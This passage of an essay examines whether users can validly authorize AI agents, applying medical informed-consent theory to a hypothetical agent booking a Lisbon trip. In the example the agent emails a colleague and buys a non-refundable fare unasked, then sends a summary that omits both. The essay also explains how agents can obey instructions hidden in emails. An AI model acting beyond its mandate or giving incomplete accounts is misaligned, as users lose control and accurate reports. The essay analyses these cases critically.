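# Can users meaningfully authorize actions by AI agents they cannot understand?

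## What does a user do when they authorize an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal someone has given it. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the person to act on its answer, an agent sends the message, changes the file or pays the bill itself. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the provider is the company that develops or runs the agent and offers it to users. Some definitions are looser. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents.

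An agent needs permission to act for a user, and users give it in small ways, such as linking an email account or typing a request. Medicine has a well-developed account of what permission achieves. A surgeon wrongs a competent patient by operating against her will, even if the operation would have done her good; with her consent, the same operation is legitimate. But under that account, the patient should understand roughly what she is agreeing to. Users often cannot follow what an agent does for them, so it is an open question whether their permission makes the agent's actions legitimate in the same way.

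### Between the instruction and the result

Suppose a user gives an assistant access to her inbox, calendar and payment card, and asks it to arrange a trip to a friend's wedding in Lisbon for no more than 900 euros. Providers already sell agents for such errands. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra advertises help with online forms, calendars and email summaries, and its demonstrations include an apartment hunt and an appointment at a motor-vehicle office.

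The assistant consists of a language model, which produces text, and conventional software that can call and run outside tools. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents similarly. The two parts work in a loop. The model receives the request and writes the first step, such as searching the inbox for the word "wedding". The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next step.

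In the trip example, the agent's search might turn up an invitation with a date and a recommended hotel. The user's calendar shows a meeting on the Friday, and the cheapest flight leaves before it ends. The agent emails a colleague to ask to move the meeting earlier, enters the user's passport number on an airline's form, accepts a non-refundable fare, and pays. The user then sees a note saying that her flight and hotel are booked for 871 euros. The note doesn't mention the email or that the fare is non-refundable.

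The best counts of how much an agent does between a user's prompt and the result come from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. A model classified the decisions in each session and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Novices set off about five actions per prompt and experts twelve. It is mildly reassuring that, in coding at least, the users least equipped to follow the agent also have fewer actions to follow per prompt. However, the sample excludes runs with no person present, which make up a substantial share of use.

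METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the most quoted measure of how long agents can work unaided, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the hours a human expert would need, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. A time horizon is not the time an agent spends running, since agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds in early 2026,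 and only about one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. This speed makes it harder for a user to supervise an agent, which may finish an afternoon's worth of skilled work while she is at lunch.

Length and speed are only part of the problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which thirty experts listed what could go wrong with agents. According to the paper, a person supervising an agent may see only the final output when the event that mattered happened earlier, in a tool call or in a subtask that the agent passed to another agent. Another company may hold the logs. The agent may also give a confident account of its own work, which encourages people to trust it over their own judgement. These are expert opinions, and the workshop measured nothing, but the Lisbon trip illustrates all of these problems. For example,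 the airline holds the record of what went into its form, and the agent's cheerful note is a confident account of its own work.

A patient user could ask for the full log and read it. She would then know what the agent did, though perhaps not which hotels it passed over or why. Reading the log would also take much of the time she had hoped to save.

### Two acts under one word

Authorization covers two quite different acts. A person can permit another to do what would otherwise be impermissible, or empower another to do what would otherwise have no effect.

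When the user lets the agent read her mail, she waives a claim. Other people have a duty not to read it, and she releases the agent from that duty. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, cites the old legal maxim behind this, that explicit consent overrides an ordinary prohibition, and gives the standard example that consent distinguishes borrowing from stealing.

Letting the agent buy a hotel room, unlike letting it read her inbox, gives it a power to act in the user's name. The agent's acceptance of the hotel's terms commits her only because she has conferred this power, and she then owes the hotel money under terms she may never have read. (Charging her card without permission would also wrong her, so a single purchase can need both a waiver and a power.) Singh also describes consent as conferring powers, but treats the two under one heading. For agents it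 is useful to separate them, because they go wrong in different ways. If the waiver for the inbox is invalid, somebody has read what they had no right to read, and the user is wronged. If the power is invalid, the hotel has also held a room in good faith, and somebody has to bear the cost. Revoking them has different effects too, since the user can stop the reading by disconnecting her inbox but cannot cancel the booking by taking back her card.

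Neither act can give an agent permission that isn't the user's to give. Singh gives the example of an agent that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice can agree for herself, but her friends still have a say. An inbox raises the same issue because it is full of messages other people wrote.

The request to arrange a trip combines the waiver and the power, and it also delegates, which means it authorizes the agent to act on the user's behalf and to choose the means. A user who tells the agent to book a particular flight at a particular price has authorized a specific action, while one who says "get me to Lisbon for under 900 euros" has set a goal and a limit and left the actions open. The 70/20 split in the Claude Code sessions suggests that users of coding agents mostly delegate in this way.

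According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to another's action under a certain description of it. A patient who agrees to be touched for a cancer examination has not agreed to be touched for any other purpose. An instruction to an AI agent such as "Arrange a trip within this budget" is much less specific. It leaves unclear whether the agent may email a colleague to move a meeting. The user may well agree to the email if asked, but she may also be annoyed if the agent sends it without asking.

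### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid when it changes what others may do. According to the usual account in medical ethics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a person gives valid consent only if they have the capacity to decide, have adequate information, choose voluntarily, and express their consent outwardly.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question, and some decisions require more of it than others. Most adults have more than enough to decide on a trip to Lisbon. Not knowing how software works doesn't mean a person lacks capacity, just as not knowing anatomy doesn't. Singh lists attention as a separate criterion, which seems right for agents because someone able to weigh a permission may still click through it while distracted.

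Whether a user authorizes an agent voluntarily depends on what voluntariness requires. On the definition most philosophers favour, coercion means getting someone's consent by threatening to leave her much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. A provider that tells the user to accept its terms or do without the agent makes no such threat, since she can still book her own flight. Singh uses a stricter standard, which requires that the person consenting not be under the power of the party who wants the consent. He points out that people accept whatever terms software companies offer, partly because the terms are too complex and partly because nobody will negotiate them. By that standard, much everyday consent to software is doubtful. The narrower definition looks adequate for a wedding trip, but less so for an employee whose firm requires her to use an agent and who may lose her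 job if she refuses.

Agents cause the most difficulty for the information condition, which in its full form requires the other party to disclose everything pertinent and the person to understand it. A provider cannot disclose the steps of a task that has not started, and the user might not understand them even if it could. Philosophers disagree about whether a fair explanation is enough or whether the person must also understand it. Software companies have long followed a much weaker rule, which Singh traces to privacy scholarship of the 1960s. Under this rule, a company tells people which of their data it will take and use, then asks them to agree. Critics object that people cannot work out how companies will later combine and share the data. This objection is stronger when an agent can act on the data as well as store it.

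"Consent" can mean a state of mind or a piece of behaviour, and neither alone gives a full account of consent. As Singh argues, a silent inner willingness does not explain how anyone else acquires a permission, while an account based only on what people communicate has trouble with slips, such as a click on the wrong button. Medicine requires some outward sign but accepts very slight ones, even a patient's not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe.

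With agents, too many acts could count as the authorization. The user may have linked her inbox in March so that the assistant could summarise newsletters, stored her card in April for a grocery order, and asked about Lisbon in May. If the search for the invitation also turns up a letter from her doctor, it is hard to say which of those acts gave the agent permission to read it.

### Four things a user may not understand

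"Users do not understand agents" can mean that they do not know how the agent works, which actions it will take, what those actions will cause, or whose aims shape its choices. Closing one of these gaps may not close the others. An engineer who helped build the assistant knows how it works but could not say which hotel it will pick.

Ignorance of how the agent works is probably the least serious kind. Patients don't have to learn pharmacology before an anaesthetic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that research participants need to know the main risks of a study but not much about the history of the disease. But a few facts about the mechanism are relevant to the risks. Michael and Roesner point out that agents unavoidably conflate instructions and data. The model receives both the user's request and the contents of her inbox as text, so it can treat a sentence in a stranger's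 email as an instruction. A user who doesn't know this will think that giving the agent access to her inbox only lets it read her mail, when it also lets anyone who has her address send the agent instructions.

The provider does not know what the agent will do either. Michael and Roesner describe agents as nondeterministic, meaning that the same request can lead to different steps on different days, and the range of possible actions has no fixed limit. Ignorance shared by both parties does not automatically invalidate consent. Bioethicists generally accept the consent of people who join early trials of a drug whose side effects nobody has discovered yet. But the doctors in such a trial can tell participants what they will do to them, and only the effects are unknown, whereas an agent's user does not know what the agent will do.

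Even a full list of actions wouldn't tell the user what they will lead to. The user could watch the agent select a fare and not realise that the airline will keep the money if the wedding date changes. Mistakes like this matter most when nobody can undo them. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share would very likely be higher for a trip, which consists largely of emails and payments, because nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The estimate also relies on an AI model's judgment of each action in isolation.

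The last gap is that the user may not know whose interests shape the agent's choices. Jenkins and colleagues describe how a single agent may combine parts that different parties wrote or operate, including a base model, a framework that coordinates the steps, plug-ins, and other agents. Any of these parties could have an interest in which Lisbon hotel the agent books; a provider might take a commission from one booking site. Such interests can affect users even if nobody intends harm. Jenkins and colleagues give the case of a financial agent that treats rich and poor users differently because the criteria it optimises favour profit. A user can know exactly what the agent booked and what it cost without knowing why it chose that hotel over another. Medical ethics addresses a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for more demanding consent grows when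 the practitioner has a conflict of interest and nobody is supervising.

Which gap in a user's understanding matters most depends on what she is authorizing. When she gives an agent access to her email, it matters much more whose purposes her messages will be used for than what order the agent reads them in. When she gives it her payment card, she needs some idea of what it might buy and what those purchases would commit her to.

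People who give blood or tissue to a biobank, which stores human samples and health data for research, face a similar problem. They have to decide now about studies that nobody can describe to them because nobody has designed them yet. Since 2018, US federal regulations have allowed people who donate blood in a medical trial to authorize its use in any future trial without agreeing to each one. Bioethicists have worked out several forms of consent for such cases, from a single broad permission to repeated requests through a digital channel. Donors have it easier than the user with the trip to Lisbon in one respect, because although they waive claims over a sample, the researchers who use it don't spend their money or make promises in their name.

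## How much must a person understand for consent to be valid?

The user who asked for a trip to Lisbon didn't know that the agent would email her colleague or buy a nonrefundable fare. Whether her consent was still valid depends partly on what the provider had to tell her, which philosophers call the disclosure requirement, and partly on what she had to understand, which they call the understanding requirement. A provider can meet the disclosure requirement even if the user doesn't understand what she is agreeing to, as when someone accepts terms of service without reading them.

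The debate about these requirements developed around patients and research participants. Its contributors were not writing about AI agents, so any conclusion about the Lisbon trip is an inference from their views. Several of them do intend their accounts to apply to consent in general, and their examples include borrowed cars, kisses and surprises.

### The standard view

*Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) describes what it calls the standard view, that the facts a researcher must disclose are the same ones a participant must understand. On this view, the researcher must disclose each fact because the participant must understand it, and consent is invalid if the researcher leaves one out or the participant doesn't understand it.

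Millum and Bromwich find this view in all the major statements of research ethics. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments, requires participants to know enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision", including the experiment's nature, length, purpose and methods, and the hazards they could reasonably expect. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote in 1978, makes investigators responsible for finding out whether participants have understood. CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, lists 26 items that researchers must explain and nine more for particular contexts, and tells them to ensure that participants have "adequately understood". Read charitably, none of these documents requires participants to know the odds of every possible harm. It might be enough for them to know roughly how likely and how bad the most common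 and the most serious harms are.

The case for the standard view is that researchers disclose risks so that people can use the information in deciding, and people can't use information they haven't understood. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave this argument a philosophical foundation in 1986. They hold that valid consent is an autonomous authorization, which requires a person to understand what they are authorizing, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Where the understanding comes from doesn't matter. Dougherty (2020) points out in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that a patient who is a medical expert may already know all she needs to. On Faden and Beauchamp's theory, her consent can be valid even if her doctor tells her nothing, although the doctor still has a duty to tell her.

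According to Dougherty's summary, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill (2007) hold that valid consent requires successful communication, in which one party comes to understand what the other had to disclose. Communication therefore fails if a patient misreads a consent form, even a flawless one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that consent can deter abuse without patients hearing or understanding every risk, as long as they can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. An AI agent's activity log could give a user that access, if she can read it.

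The user's authorization of the Lisbon trip looks poor by any of these standards. The terms of the fare would have mattered to her decision, so on Faden and Beauchamp's theory she did not autonomously authorize that purchase. Her request gave a destination and a budget. She communicated with no one about her colleague, so by Manson and O'Neill's standard there was no communication about the email.

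Autonomy may not fully explain why consent requires understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His refusal isn't autonomous in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, yet surgeons still may not operate on him against his will. A refusal therefore seems to count even when it rests on a misunderstanding that might invalidate consent. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, keeps the demand for information but gives it a different basis, arguing that ignorance and false belief undermine a person's consent but not her autonomy. The same asymmetry between refusal and consent applies to AI agents. If a user won't link her inbox because she wrongly believes the agent would publish her mail, the provider must still respect her refusal.

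### How much participants understand

People often fail to understand what researchers tell them, which is a problem for the standard view. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of people who had joined clinical trials or whose children had. About three quarters understood that they were taking part in research, and about as many knew they could withdraw at any time. Two thirds understood the risks and side effects, but only 55% could name one. Only 52% understood randomization, which means assigning treatments by chance. These proportions had not risen in thirty years.

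These figures partly measure memory. Some studies questioned people right after they had agreed, while others waited months or years. The largest group, 1,789 people, answered about five years after the trial. Still, nobody who works on consent seems to think better timing would eliminate the problem. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed the research in *The reality of informed consent* and also found that patients' comprehension was limited.

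Evidence from biobanks is more relevant to agents, because many of the patients surveyed were unsure what they were permitting and whom they were permitting to do it. *Secondary research use of personal medical data* reports on surveys of patients' understanding of broad consent, a single permission that covers a range of future studies. Among 5,258 Dutch patients, 92% knew that consenting would bring them no immediate personal benefit, but only 54% answered correctly about the scientific scope of the permission and 59% about its use by outside researchers. In a smaller German survey, 46% and 32% answered correctly on those two points. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes one Swedish biobank where only 65% of participants were aware that they had consented to donate a blood sample, and 32% knew that they could withdraw.

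According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2019), Laura Beskow, Kevin Weinfurt and their team wanted to test a simplified consent form for a biobank, so they needed a measure of comprehension. A panel of experts from several disciplines agreed, by a majority of at least 70%, on the facts a person must understand to give valid consent. The team then quizzed prospective participants. Anyone who got an item wrong reread that part of the form and answered another question on the same topic. According to Bioethics Today, adequate understanding required a perfect score, which only about two thirds of people achieved.

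When the team went back to the experts, more than 30% of them on several items would not exclude a willing person who had failed to understand a fact the panel had called essential. Millum and Bromwich report that many of the experts could not reconcile this reluctance with their own views about informed consent. Beskow came to think that understanding might be better seen as "an ethical aspiration" than as a requirement (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2019).

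The experts may have set the wrong standard, or they may have abandoned a sound one when they saw how many people it would exclude. The study doesn't show which. A perfect score is also a demanding requirement, and giving a sample to a biobank is not very dangerous. The experts' hesitation is evidence against requiring people to understand every item on a long list for their consent to be valid, but it doesn't show that consent can be valid without any understanding.

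Millum and Bromwich make a similar argument about the whole field. If researchers believed the standard view, they would regard the comprehension data as evidence of widespread wrongdoing and would halt trials until they could test every participant's understanding, but they haven't. Their inaction is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers have obvious reasons not to stop their own trials. Koch (2024), in *Reimagining Informed Consent*, responds to poor comprehension in the opposite way and wants the law to require that the patient actually understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. US courts now ask almost only whether the doctor disclosed enough, which encourages doctors to overwhelm patients with information.

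It may also be unclear what the quizzes should measure. Bair (2026), in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, observes that institutions treat understanding as a private mental state that people reach once they have received adequate information. The evidence on comprehension gives little support to the assumption that adequate information leads to understanding.

### A risk nobody knows and a risk somebody hides

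Gopal Sreenivasan was among the first to argue that the standard view itself is at fault. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) argues that its proponents mistake an ideal for a minimum standard and wrongly hold investigators solely responsible for whether participants understand. The view would also force many otherwise ethical studies to end, because many participants confuse research with personal medical care (the "therapeutic misconception").

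His positive argument, as Bromwich (2014) reconstructs it in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, is that the purpose of understanding is to let people protect their own interests. If an independent committee has checked that a trial is a good bet for the participant, counting only the benefit to her, then her interests are safe whether or not she understands the odds. Bromwich replies that hardly any trials meet this description, because research nearly always adds procedures that don't benefit the participant, such as extra biopsies or lumbar punctures. In the few studies that add none, people who believe that the treatment is for their own good are right, so they have no misconception to excuse. The argument would help providers of AI agents even less, since no independent committee checks that a given booking is in the user's interest.

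Millum and Bromwich make a better argument using a pair of cases. An experimental drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B, and nobody knows about C or D. She discloses A and B, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant agrees. In the second case, she also knows about C but doesn't disclose it. Everything else is the same. The consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second. The first judgment is hard to reject, since otherwise nobody could validly consent to an early drug trial. But the participant understands the same facts in both cases, so a gap in his understanding can't be what makes his consent invalid in the second.

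A defender of the standard view could say that the participant must understand whatever the researcher knows and ought to tell him. That gives the right answers, but it abandons the reason for requiring understanding, which was to let him protect his interests or act on his own values. He is equally badly placed to do so in both cases. Suppose instead that he must understand whatever he could have found out. Then it would absurdly follow that his consent is invalid merely because an acquaintance who had read an unpublished study about C was available to ask.

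Millum and Bromwich locate the fault in what the researcher does. By hiding C, she controls what the participant can consider, and so controls his decision. They call this fraudulent disclosure, even if her motive is good, such as sparing him worry. Omissions can deceive as effectively as lies. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a headache from it, and a form that lists other risks but omits headaches implies that there is no such risk.

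From this they derive a test with three parts. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if and only if

- she knows it,
- she has reason to think it relevant to the other person's decision, and
- she judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it.

In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) describe a patient who is terrified of beards and joins a trial without knowing that its lead investigator has one. He would have refused if he had known. They argue that his consent is still valid, because his doctor had no reason to think the beard mattered.

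Disclosure must also take a form people can use. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish has not disclosed them to him. Millum and Bromwich argue that researchers who keep using methods they know to fail, when better ones are available, risk the same illegitimate control. They note that medical consent forms look much like online terms and conditions, which most people accept without reading closely. A provider of AI agents that knows this and still puts its warnings in such terms is open to the same objection.

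The three-part test gives different results for different parts of the trip. Nobody withheld the terms of the fare when the user made her request, because nobody had found the fare yet. But when she linked her inbox, the provider presumably knew that the agent could treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction. Most people would want to know that before also sharing a payment card, and would expect the provider to tell them. If the provider said nothing, and she would have refused had she known, her consent is invalid. If she would have linked everything anyway, then on this account the provider disrespected her but her consent is still valid. The same reasoning would apply to any commission the provider takes from a hotel site.

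### The minimum

Consent requires more than disclosure. If a patient mishears a doctor's request to draw blood as a question about the traffic, his "yes" is not consent to the blood draw. Millum and Bromwich conclude that a person must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to, but doesn't have to understand the risks or the purpose. They point out that a person can lend someone a car without knowing why the borrower wants it, but nobody can agree to an act without knowing which act it is.

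"What he is consenting to" is ambiguous, because any act fits many descriptions, from "doing something to your body" to an account of the needle's path in millimetres. Millum and Bromwich choose among them by the function of consent, which is to release a particular person from a particular duty. The person giving consent must therefore understand which duty that is. Much of what he agrees to goes unsaid. A patient who agrees to a blood draw has agreed to a thin needle in the arm and the loss of a little blood, so a nurse who took two pints could not use his agreement as a defence.

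Their hard case concerns a squeamish patient, Vincent, whose doctor asks to insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. The needle is far wider than the kind used to draw blood, and Vincent, who looks away, would refuse if he saw it. Millum and Bromwich say that his consent covers only the needles that both he and the doctor meant. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the wide one, even if it surprises him. If he meant the ordinary kind and she meant medical needles in general, he has consented only to the ordinary kind. If he meant the ordinary kind and she meant specifically the wide one, they have failed to communicate and he has consented to nothing.

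The same analysis applies to a permission screen that asks to "use your email." A user who takes this to mean whatever an assistant normally does with email has permitted the agent to send messages. If the user takes it to mean reading and the provider means both reading and sending, the user has permitted only reading. If the user takes it to mean reading and the provider means sending, the user has permitted nothing. The click is the same in all three cases, so the provider can't tell what the user has permitted, though it could easily ask about reading and sending separately.

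Millum and Bromwich suggest that quite few research participants may have given invalid consent. The biobank figures give some reason to doubt this. A third of the Swedish participants did not know they had consented to donate blood, and nearly half of the Dutch patients were wrong about the scope of the permission, which is a large part of what they were consenting to. Forgetting may explain part of the Swedish result, but users can also forget software permissions that remain in force. A user who linked her inbox in March may no longer realise in May that an agent can use it.

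So low a minimum could let people enter serious danger without thinking it through. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who has epilepsy and is joining an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window during the explanation and skims the form. His consent is valid because he knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, but Millum and Bromwich agree that it still seems wrong to enrol him. Researchers also have a separate duty to help people decide well, which is more demanding when the stakes are higher, as in brain surgery compared with a blood sample. By the same reasoning, a provider would have to give a user much more help with her pension than with a weekend in Lisbon.

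US law makes a similar distinction. Koch explains that a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg commits battery, because the patient never agreed to that operation. If the patient agreed to the operation but the surgeon left out its risks, the claim is for negligence. In almost every state the patient must then show that a reasonable person who knew the risks would have refused.

Millum and Bromwich hold that a researcher who doesn't disclose a well-known risk because she neglected to read about it has failed in her professional duty. But she hasn't exercised illegitimate control, so in their view the participant's consent is still valid. This is awkward when applied to companies, because a provider that neglected to test how its agent behaves with a payment card would be in a better position, as far as consent goes, than one that tested it and kept quiet about the results.

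### What a person must know even if nobody can tell her

Dougherty avoids this result by starting from a duty to help. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian takes a shortcut through the site and is hurt. The officials can say that it was her choice only if they put her in a decent position to make it, for instance by posting warnings. Similarly, a doctor who fails to mention that prostate surgery causes sterility can't rely on the signature of a patient who would have refused on that ground. The failure need not involve control or deceit. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because he thinks nobody reads them has still let his participants down.

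The duty to disclose covers whatever the person seeking consent can reasonably be expected to know, even if he doesn't know it. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 could not have warned of dangers that nobody had discovered, but one who did it in 2000 could have. The provider of an untested AI agent is plausibly in the second researcher's position. It can reasonably be expected to find out what its product does with people's money, so choosing not to find out doesn't excuse it from the duty.

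The duty requires only reasonable steps, and it leaves the other person some responsibility. Dougherty thinks that someone who ticks a box without reading terms of reasonable length can't complain later that she didn't know what was in them. Someone who tries to understand and fails can sometimes accept the risk of going ahead anyway. She needs some idea of how likely and how bad the outcomes are, but she doesn't need to know exactly what they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar recent proposals. Keren and Lev (2022) hold that consent can be valid if the person knows she understands poorly and therefore withholds judgment, and Villiger (2024) holds that it can be valid if she knows this and still prefers to go ahead. These proposals suit users of AI agents fairly well, provided the users know how little they understand.

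But Dougherty argues that some ignorance invalidates consent even when nobody is to blame for it. In his example, a refugee is trapped in a partly destroyed shelter. A medic could pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysing him; wait for engineers who can free him safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills him; or prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush his foot. They have no language in common. She gestures that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. She has done all she could to inform him, and he knows roughly what she is offering to do. Dougherty still denies that the thumbs-up is valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. In his view, the medic has to decide based on the refugee's interests instead, as she would if the refugee were unconscious.

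If that is right, valid consent requires some understanding of major risks, benefits and alternatives, beyond what anyone was able to disclose. Dougherty defends this requirement by appealing to the purpose of consent. People's rights protect them from others, and consent lets them lower that protection when it suits them. Requiring too little understanding would leave the protection worth little, while requiring too much would prevent dealings that people value. The requirement applies when the party relying on the consent knows that it results from the other's ignorance, so the researcher of 1900, who didn't know there was anything to be ignorant of, didn't violate it.

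Millum and Bromwich could answer that the refugee did consent to being moved, and that the medic must still consider what is best for him because she has a duty of care. Both sides would then give her the same advice, but if she moved him carelessly and paralysed him, they would disagree about whether she had only cared for him badly or had also moved him without his consent. Dougherty's answer seems better when the stakes are this high, because the refugee's thumbs-up would be a weak defence for what she did.

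Dougherty suggests working out what a person must know by imagining that communication is impossible and asking what she would still have to understand. For the trip, the user must know only that the agent could waste up to 900 euros, that it will give personal details to other companies, and that she could book the trip herself. Most adults would know this without being told, but they are less likely to know about instructions hidden in strangers' emails. If a provider's own research shows that people link their inboxes only because they don't know about this danger, and the danger is serious, then on Dougherty's principle the provider can't rely on their consent until they understand it, and a paragraph in the terms of service would not be enough.

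### What the request covers when the agent chooses

These philosophers all broadly agree that the user must know what she is agreeing to. With an agent, this is the hardest part to define, because nobody had chosen the actions when she typed her request. If she had to agree to the particular flight, form and email, no delegation could be valid, but if agreeing to "whatever gets me to Lisbon" were enough, she would have consented to anything the agent did to get her there.

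Dougherty shows that a person can validly consent without predicting what will happen. In one of his cases, a nurse tells a patient that the doctor will put a tube down his throat to take cells from his stomach. The patient is wrongly convinced that the tube will carry a camera instead, but says he is happy with either. His consent is still valid because he could conceive of the biopsy and included it in his "yes". Likewise, a user can authorize a flight on any of three airlines without knowing which one the agent will pick.

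A surprise is the more difficult case. Taylor asks to surprise Cameron without saying how, and Cameron says yes. Cameron seems to have consented to something without knowing even roughly what it is, which would mean that even the most basic understanding requirement is mistaken or empty. Dougherty thinks there is a good reply, though he calls the argument delicately balanced. People have an implicit idea of what a surprise might involve. If it turns out to be a punch, Cameron can fairly object that nobody had that kind of thing in mind. Cameron therefore agreed to a class of actions limited by that implicit idea.

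Asking an agent to "arrange a trip for under 900 euros" plausibly authorizes the ordinary steps of arranging a trip, such as comparing flights, filling in forms and paying, but not selling the user's bicycle to raise the money. The email to her colleague is a borderline case. If it would never have occurred to her that an assistant might move a meeting, then on this analysis she did not authorize the email, even though she might not have minded it.

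Dougherty makes the case harder by supposing that Cameron had no idea the surprise was possible: Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl by themselves. Cameron could not have had even an implicit idea of this. One could say that Cameron didn't consent to it, and that it was permissible only because Cameron wanted a new experience. That answer doesn't help much when an AI agent finds an unfamiliar way to reach its goal. Suppose the agent opens an airline credit card in the user's name because the sign-up discount brings the fare under 900 euros. She wanted a cheap trip, not a new experience, so neither her consent nor her desires clearly cover the card.

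People have long authorized others to act for them, and Millum and Bromwich count authorizing a broker to sell one's shares as an ordinary case of consent. But a client who tells her broker to sell knows what kind of thing the broker will do. With a human travel agent, she at least shares a lifetime of experience of what travel agents do and don't do. People haven't had long to form similar expectations about AI agents, and any they form may soon be out of date, since each new version can do more than the last. An AI agent can probably take more kinds of action than the user and provider both have in mind.

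### Who must tell the user, and when

Consent gives permission only to a particular party. Millum and Bromwich note that a patient who lets her doctor draw her blood has not permitted anyone else to stick a needle in her arm. So it matters who receives the user's consent. It is doubtful that the agent can receive it, because the recipient has duties to disclose and must answer for breaking them, and it is far from clear that software can have duties. The provider can have these duties and receive consent. Millum and Bromwich allow that a person may waive her rights towards a collective whose members she doesn't know, and Dougherty allows an institution to make disclosures for those who act in its name. The most natural reading is that the user permits the provider to use the agent to handle her mail and money. If the agent hands part of the job to another company's agent, it is unclear whether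 she has permitted that company to do anything.

Treating the provider as the recipient of consent makes it unclear what the recipient knows. Nobody who works there knows that this user's fare is non-refundable, but that fact appeared on the airline's page, went into the model's input, and influenced what the model wrote next. The three-part test requires a party to disclose only what it knows, so if a company doesn't know what its software has retrieved, it withheld nothing from the user. Dougherty's standard of what one can reasonably be expected to know avoids this loophole, because the provider built the software that collects the fare's terms and could have built it to pass them on. That seems the right standard for agents, since otherwise a provider could escape its duties by making sure that no employee looked.

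The user gave her permission before the agent found the fare, but it seems the agent still had to tell her the terms before paying. Millum and Bromwich consider a similar case in a footnote, in which a researcher gets someone's consent and then learns of risk C before the trial starts. They find it clearly implausible that the researcher could keep the risk to herself. The agent was in much the same position on the airline's payment page, where it had the terms in its input and had not yet spent the money.

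This doesn't mean the agent must report everything it finds. By delegating, the user chose not to hear about most of it, much as, in Dougherty's view, a person who agrees to a surprise gives up the right to know what it will be. The agent only has to tell her what she would still reasonably expect to hear. She wouldn't expect a message about which row she will sit in, but she probably would expect one before the agent spends several hundred euros that she can't get back if the wedding moves. Buying a fare was clearly part of the job, so the agent only had to tell her about the terms and let her object. Emailing her colleague may not have been part of the job, and if it wasn't, the agent needed her permission to do it.

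The agent writes its final note after it has paid, so the note can't make the user's earlier consent any better informed. The provider may still owe her an honest account. Dougherty recognises duties of disclosure meant to hold professionals to account, and argues that breaking them doesn't by itself undo anyone's consent. A politician who conceals a donation does wrong, but if a neighbour who would have disapproved of it invites him to dinner, he isn't trespassing. The note's omissions do affect the user's later consent, however. If she is pleased with a note that leaves out the email and the terms of the fare, and therefore asks the agent to plan her next trip, the provider has withheld the sort of fact she would want to know before agreeing again.

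## What do people misunderstand even after they have been informed?

Even if a provider tells a user everything she would reasonably expect to hear, in language she can follow, she could still be wrong about whose purposes the agent's choices serve. Medical researchers have studied a similar mistake, the "therapeutic misconception", since Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named it in 1982. Many people who join a clinical trial believe that the doctors running it will choose whatever is best for them personally, and some still believe this after signing a form that explains otherwise.

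### The first interviews

*Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) describes interviews that Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz conducted with participants in psychiatric research. The trials assigned patients to groups at random, gave some a placebo (a dummy treatment) or no treatment, and kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting what. Many patients still thought the researchers had picked a medication to suit them.

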